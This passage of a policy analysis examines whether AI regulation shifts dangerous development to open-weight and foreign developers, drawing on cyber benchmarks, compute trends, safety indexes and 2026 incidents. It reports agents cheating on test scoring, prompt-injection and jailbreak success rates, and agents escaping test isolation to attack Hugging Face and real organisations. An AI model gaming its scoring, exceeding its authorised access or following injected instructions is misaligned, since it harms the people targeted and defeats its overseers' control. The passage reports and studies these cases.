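| Best available, January to May 2026 | Many subjects, mostly public tests | 4 on average, or 6 on a stricter count |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five subjects, some non-public tests | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
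| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Combined hacking index | 6 to 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as of December 2026 | Comparison with earlier leading scores | About 3 |

The GLM-5.3 figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the 93-day figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). An open-weight model can be only a few months behind and still far weaker if the leaders have just made a big advance. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on a widely used index, while the leading closed model scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

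AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its July result whether open-weight models would match the advance made by Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Anthropic described it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to break into a system. Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

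By late September, Anthropic's researchers thought the head start was over. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's newest model also has strong cyber capabilities, five months after the Mythos announcement. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the danger of open weights, but others also found GLM-5.3 capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 per release.

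Results still vary from test to test on how GLM-5.3 compares with the leading models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it beat two leading American models at finding known flaws but trailed both at developing exploits. In November an Israeli security firm reported that GLM-5.3 and a DeepSeek model matched or beat five closed models at finding flaws planted in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* cautions that the results depended partly on the firm's own software and on which companies ran the models. Whether the true delay is three months or eight makes little difference to a law that has to cover such models, because a legislature usually needs more than eight months to act.

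None of these figures measures secret development, because Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek announce their models and want people to use them. The delay measures how soon a capability becomes available to anyone who can download and run a large model. An unknown laboratory working from scratch would have to match some of the most skilled developers in the world to do as well. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) suggests that the simplest explanation for how such a small model could match leading American ones is that Z.ai is very good at building models. The company dates from 2019 and has worked on the GLM series since at least 2021.

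The hacking results also can't tell us about biological weapons. AISI says explicitly that nobody should draw conclusions from them about other capabilities.

### How quickly the computing requirement falls

A developer that can't wait for a published model, or doesn't want to depend on one, can train its own. This takes less computation over time because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses results from more than 200 language models between 2012 and 2023. It estimates that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of skill at predicting text halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold fall each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months.

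Suppose a developer has just reached some dangerous capability with 10²⁶ operations. The number of years until a tenth of that is enough equals the logarithm of 10 divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the required operations fall each year. The table shows a slow rate from the edge of that interval, the central rate, and a rate slightly faster than any in the interval.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until 10²⁵ is enough | Time until 10²⁴ is enough |
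|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, the original run would cost about $84 million and the run of 10²⁵ operations about $8.4 million. Chips also improve each year, so the price would fall faster than the number of operations.

The sixfold rate is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and that DeepSeek trained V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, with 3.3 × 10²⁴, a fall of about 2.8-fold a year. V3 also scored seven points higher on the index, so the computation needed to equal GPT-4 must have fallen faster. But one pair of models can't establish a trend, and Ho and colleagues measured text prediction, which is very different from building a weapon or breaking into a network. The rows of the table are therefore not forecasts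 for any particular danger.

Open-weight models catch up in months instead of years, faster than more efficient methods alone would explain. If efficiency triples each year, the computation needed falls by only about half in eight months. Yet DeepSeek's R1 model of May 2025 scored level with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, with an estimated one-eighth of the computation. Part of the difference may come from errors in the estimates, tuning for public tests, or better methods at DeepSeek. Developers who come later may also learn from the leaders' published results, and sometimes from the output of their models. A company without that help might take closer to the times in the table.

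### Why training computation has become a weaker signal

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that legal thresholds based on training computation do not reliably separate more capable models from less capable ones. Kimi K2.5, trained with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, scores slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, which may have taken 5 × 10²⁶. The Grok figure is speculative, but if it is even roughly right, a model below the European threshold of 10²⁵ is about as capable as one well above California's threshold of 10²⁶.

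One reason is that developers now get more from the later stages of training. Z.ai built its August model, GLM-5.3, on the same base model as its June model, GLM-5.2, and did more post-training, the training that comes after the base model is made. The company said that "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). An official who had recorded only the computation used for the base model would have seen no difference between the two.

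Computation at the time of use matters too, because a model can do better with more time to work on a problem. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. With a budget of two million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), it could complete half of the hacking tasks that take a human expert about 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens and the same training computation, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. Lyptus found that this measure had been doubling every 5.7 months as new models came out, so the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress.

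Cheap open-weight models make it easier to pay for those extra tokens. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per short task, while a closed model of similar ability cost $12.50. A buyer could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with the closed model. Extra attempts don't always help, though, and a model that lacks a skill entirely may fail every time.

The third weakness comes from distillation. A model trained on a larger model's output benefits from computation that someone else paid for and that isn't counted in its own total. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

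Some evidence suggests that distillation passes on ordinary skills more easily than dangerous ones. In July 2026, British and American officials tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model never achieved full control of the target in 41 exploit-building tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. In a 32-step simulated attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

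The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a developer that trained on Claude's answers would collect few examples of it. If this is right, strict safeguards at the largest developers also slow down anyone who trains on their models' answers. But GLM-5.3 showed strong exploit-building ability only a few weeks after the Kimi K3 tests, so the obstacle was either temporary or particular to Moonshot.

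Regulators can still learn a lot from training computation about which developers are attempting something nobody has done before, because few developers would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a run they didn't need. It is a much weaker guide to whether a particular small model is safe to ignore.

### Developers in other countries

American and European inspectors have no access to a Chinese developer, but they may still be able to observe its work. The officials who tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 published their results on 23 July, a week after the model's release and before the date Moonshot had planned for publishing the weights. Satellites can photograph a data centre in any country. Epoch AI sets a lower minimum size for the sites it tracks outside the United States, because most of the sites it tracks are American. In November it published a report on a Huawei data centre at Horinger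 in China.

Foreign governments can't easily see what developers do before they release a model. The July tests gave officials no information about models that Moonshot was still training or had decided not to release. Officials also couldn't have required Moonshot to change Kimi K3 if the results had been worse.

A shortage of chips limits what these companies can do. The United States recently tightened its rules on renting computing capacity to Chinese customers in other Asian countries, and Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed releases as a result. Data centres in the region reportedly now have spare capacity. Some Chinese developers are turning to Huawei's chips, but Huawei's next chip will perform about 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's newest. American companies have also strengthened their defences against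 distillation. Together, these changes might lengthen the Chinese delay, now three to six months, to about nine.

This is a forecast by a technology magazine, and Raschka's count for December was 93 days. Still, the reported delay at Z.ai suggests that chip controls can affect developers that no safety law covers. The controls work best on training runs that need many advanced chips. They would probably do little about a capability that the Chinese companies have already reached and published.

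### Training spread over many places

Most large training runs keep their chips close together because the chips have to exchange results constantly. If a run could use ordinary internet connections between distant sites, its operators wouldn't need one large building, and satellite images would be less useful for finding it. Researchers have made this more practical by having each group of chips train separately for a while and then share a compressed summary of its changes to the model.

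*INTELLECT-2* (Prime Intellect, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained partly on contributors' computers around the world. Those computers generated answers to practice problems, which the project used to improve the model. The project started from an existing open-weight model, so it avoided the most expensive stage of training.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a more demanding attempt, in which participants trained a model with 72 billion parameters from scratch over the internet, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 5 × 10²³ operations. That is impressive for computers linked over the internet, but OpenAI used about 40 times as many operations for GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, and California's threshold is about 200 times as high.

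If efficiency triples each year, a run of that size would take almost five years to match what 10²⁶ operations can do today. If it grows sixfold each year, that would take about three years. These projects will also get bigger, so the real time could be much shorter. Even so, someone has to buy the chips, keep them somewhere and pay for the electricity. A public project with many participants is also hard to keep secret. For the next few years, unnoticed training runs are likely to be more numerous among a large cloud company's customers than on the internet at large.

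### Which work could move, and how dangerous it would be

Whether work could migrate out of oversight depends on how new the capability is:

| Capability | To another firm | To another country | Into another form at the same company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet reached by anyone | Unlikely for a small firm | Possible for a few large developers, mostly in sites that satellites can find | Easy, because outsiders can't see which models a company is training or using |
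| Reached by the leaders within the past year | Possible for a skilled and well-funded firm | Chinese developers already do it | Easy, including by improving an existing model |
| Reached by the leaders two or more years ago | Possible for small firms, and for individuals if someone has published the weights | Possible wherever people can get a modest number of chips | Possible, but the company gains less by it |

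Of all the rows, the first gives the least reason to worry about hidden laboratories but the most reason to worry about hidden models. A company that wanted to build something unprecedented would need a site that Epoch AI could probably find, but outside officials would learn about the model only if someone told them. For the newest dangers, internal deployment at the large developers is therefore the form of migration that oversight most needs to prevent.

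The last row includes individuals because models that run on ordinary computers are only a short time behind the leading ones. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

An older capability is less dangerous if society has adapted to it. Defenders can use the delay to repair software, although the Firefox result shows that attackers can use the repairs to work out where to look. A delay helps less against biological weapons, because developing a vaccine and giving it to everyone takes much longer than updating a browser. A model that can help someone make such a weapon could therefore be almost as dangerous two years later, when far more people would be able to train or run one like it.

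## Whether less visible developers are less careful, and whether work has moved to them

The harm from a model two years behind the frontier depends partly on how careful its developer is. If developers outside the regulatory perimeter are careless, any work that moves to them becomes more dangerous. But their carelessness wouldn't show that oversight caused the work to move, since they might have grown just as fast without the oversight.

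Public evidence suggests that the leading developers are generally more careful than the companies that trail them, with some obvious exceptions. It doesn't show that oversight has caused work to move to other developers.

### Grades for published safety practices

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the safety practices of nine companies. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, news reports and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. The overall score is the average of the six grades, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

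| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

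Five of these companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House accord, either directly or through a parent company. They scored 1.78 on average, against 0.64 for the other four. But xAI scored below Z.ai and Alibaba, neither of which had published a safety framework. Mistral, the leading European developer, came last, although the European Union has some of the strictest rules. All nine companies are well known, so we can't infer from the index how an obscure laboratory behaves.

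Oversight may explain part of the gap. The institute reports that the five American companies published or updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Rules can widen the difference between covered and uncovered developers by improving what the covered ones publish, without making anyone else less careful. The institute criticises the frameworks because they sometimes lack measurable limits or independent audits, and it criticises Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause development unilaterally.

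The index measures disclosure more than safety. A company gets credit for answering the survey and for endorsing a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe. The institute admits that it can't easily distinguish a company that does little from one that publishes little. It also can't verify companies' claims or judge how well they protect their model weights from theft, which matters a great deal if the worry is dangerous models spreading.

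*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives 13 developers a score out of 100 for disclosure alone. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI, a research institute that helped to publicise the index, notes that the 2025 edition used new criteria, so part of the fall may not reflect any change in behaviour.

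IBM, which isn't usually counted among the frontier developers, scored 95 on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14, while members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry group, scored in the middle. Transparency may depend more on a company's customers than on its size. The index reports that the four developers that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the other nine for explaining how they built their models.

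According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, seven companies chose to submit their own reports. The researchers wrote reports for the other six, including Anthropic, which leads the AI Safety Index.

### How the models behave in outside tests

Testing a model shows more about its developer's care than reading the developer's policies. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Z.ai had published no test results of its own on hacking or safeguards.

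UK AISI and CAISI likewise found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from building exploits or attacking a simulated network. In a 2025 US jailbreaking test, DeepSeek's models responded to 94% of malicious prompts, compared with 8% for American models, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates", according to NIST. An article in Just Security that calls Chinese safeguards "consistently weak" also advocates direct US action against Chinese developers. These interests are a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, and the British government's part in the Kimi K3 test provides some.

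A more basic problem is that most of the American models in these tests were closed, while the Chinese ones were open-weight. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters that check requests and answers. A developer that publishes weights can't make users keep such filters, and CAISI warns that users can also remove the model's tendency to refuse. The comparison therefore partly reflects the decision to publish weights. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, calls these models the "lawless openly diffused frontier". Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but his phrase rightly locates the danger in open release, because even a careful developer has no control over what people do with open-weight models.

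Prominent companies have some of the best and some of the worst results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of 17 tests from the AI security company Gray Swan. One test measures how often a model cheats on ordinary tasks, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for two Anthropic models. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot did badly, but so did two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7, which cheated in 50.9%. Results can also vary widely within one company, as Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

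Another test hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. Attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the 17 tests and signed the White House accord, so neither a company's prominence nor its interest in testing guarantees a robust model.

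Small differences in these rates can matter because attackers keep trying. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, participants got past the safeguards of the most resistant model in 0.3% of attempts and those of the least resistant in 11.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts on the most resistant model, and a 91% chance in 20 attempts on the least resistant. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from their failures, but the calculation shows why even the leading developers' safeguards give limited protection.

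Outside testers can also improve a model before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an early version of OpenAI's model with its separate biological filters switched off. That version rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix added a second layer of protection. All this took less than three weeks. A smaller developer could arrange similar tests, but it has less reason to if no law or customer requires them.

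### The accidents of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the highest grades in the AI Safety Index, were also responsible for the best-documented AI accidents of 2026. Both accidents became public after the index's cutoff for evidence. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

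On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that one model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Meta and Google had similar cases during tests by Irregular, a contractor. UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

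These cases make it hard to argue that the danger lies mainly with unknown laboratories. But the public learns about an accident only if somebody detects it, traces it to a model and discloses it. Suppose a large developer has 10 accidents, detects eight and discloses six, while a small one has 20, detects four and discloses one. The public would see six times as many accidents at the large developer, although it had half as many.

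The Hugging Face case shows why tracing incidents matters. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A developer that kept poor records might never have found out. SB 53 adds to this bias because it requires the largest developers to report critical incidents but does not require most others to do so. UK AISI notes that people can run copies of open-weight models on private systems that nobody monitors.

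The leading developers may still have more accidents of this kind than anyone else, because they run many agents and their agents are better at hacking. Victims' reports would be less biased than developers' disclosures, but victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic's suspension of its newest models in June 2026 is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of whether restricting a named developer moves work elsewhere. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its statement (quoted in Willison, 2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration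 lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reported that businesses around the world were reassessing their dependence on American technology. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of competing models, Anthropic's share of traffic fell during June while the share of Z.ai's GLM models rose.

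That fits the migration argument, but Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the suspension began, and a strong, cheap new model would have attracted customers even without the suspension. Total traffic on OpenRouter also grew, from about 24 trillion tokens in the week from 2 June to 32 trillion in the week from 23 June. If Anthropic's share had fallen from 25% to 20% over that period, its traffic would still have risen from 6 trillion to 6.4 trillion tokens. A falling share can therefore mean that new work went elsewhere while existing customers stayed.

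Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it. Customers could also switch to Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, which remained available according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, Opus 4.8 passed 61% of the checks and GLM-5.2 passed 42%, so the closest substitute for ordinary programming came from the same company.

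Hackers had more reason to leave Anthropic because its safeguards block advanced hacking requests. OpenRouter's totals don't show what people used the models for, so we can't tell from them whether any dangerous work moved.

The government also intervened at OpenAI by asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at first, and the public release followed on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). A comparison that summer between Anthropic and OpenAI, its main rival, would therefore be between two developers under government pressure.

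### The training pauses and the state laws

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work after the accidents. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026).

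These pauses can show what happens when a leader slows down, but they can't isolate the effect of legal duties, because the companies chose to pause. They were also short. OpenAI had a new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale by 17 November. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, but it must have started work on the model before OpenAI announced its first pause. Customers could keep using the existing models during the pauses, so usage figures might not have changed even if a longer pause would have driven many customers away.

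The state laws provide even less of a test. California's SB 53 has applied only since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong a week after the Californian law took effect. The company was worth $7 billion then and $65 billion by mid-July, according to CAISI. A Californian disclosure law could not plausibly have caused that rise, especially as Z.ai's revenue had doubled every year since 2022.

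The White House accord gave developers little reason to move work. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* says its commitments don't seem to go much further than promises the leading companies had already made. A lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and improve them more slowly. That would have given customers a reason to switch to other developers, but the accusation isn't evidence that any did.

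No published study appears to have compared hiring, investment or company locations before and after any of these measures. Even well-documented departures from large developers would not by themselves show that the measures had moved work elsewhere, because researchers also leave for money, for independence or because they think their employer is reckless.

### Other reasons for outsiders to grow

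Price alone could explain a lot of the growth. Fortune (2026) reports that a million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. But cheaper tokens don't always make a task cheaper, since a weaker model may need more attempts. In the 2025 American test, American models cost about a third less than DeepSeek's for similar tasks, while in the 2026 British hacking tests DeepSeek was far cheaper.

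The growth also began before the American government restricted anyone's models. CAISI reported in 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen more than 1,000% since that January, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. DeepSeek V3.1 handled 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter in its first four weeks.

Governments want AI that no foreign power can switch off. The AI Daily Brief collected headlines from the June 2026 G7 summit about Western fears of an American "kill switch" and President Macron's search for a way around the ban on Anthropic's models. This reason for changing suppliers is hard to separate from oversight, because the ban itself increased the fear. But a French ministry that wants a dependable supplier isn't trying to escape safety duties. If it chose Mistral for that reason, it would still be relying on the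 company that scored lowest in the AI Safety Index.

Many customers also want to run a model on their own machines, perhaps to keep data private or adapt the model to their needs. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, argues that companies that host open-weight models themselves want reasonable safety built in. Choosing an open-weight model therefore doesn't show that a company wants fewer safeguards.

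### Data that could separate the causes

The studies of bank lending could isolate the effect of rules because economists could track individual loans and borrowers. AI researchers would need similarly detailed records:

| Possible cause | What it would predict | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on named developers | Customers who lost a model move more than similar customers who didn't | Each customer's spending with every supplier, by week |
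| Lower prices | Customers move when prices change, whether or not rules do | Prices and usage of each model, by week |
| National policy | Customers in some countries move much more than others | Usage by country and type of customer |
| Demand for private use | Self-hosted use grows even when closed models are cheap and available | Downloads, surveys and orders for chips |

Researchers could estimate the effect of the June suspension by comparing companies that had begun using Fable 5 with similar companies that used only Opus 4.8. Suppose the first group moved 10% of its spending to Chinese models by the end of June and the second moved 7%. GLM-5.2's release and low price would have affected both groups, so the suspension would account for about three percentage points. Researchers would also need several weeks of earlier data to check that the two groups had been behaving alike. July's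 figures would show whether customers came back once Fable 5 returned.

To find out whether development had moved, researchers would need records of training runs from cloud companies. A cluster of runs just below 10²⁶ operations that appeared only after SB 53 took effect would be good evidence that developers were avoiding the threshold. Researchers would also have to test the models from those runs, since work doesn't necessarily become more dangerous when it moves.

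Irani and colleagues had nearly 100,000 observations, whereas SB 53's fullest duties apply to only a handful of companies, so one large developer's change of strategy could distort any comparison between them. Researchers would therefore have to follow customers, projects and individual employees. Most of the records they need belong to the developers and cloud companies, which have no duty to share them.
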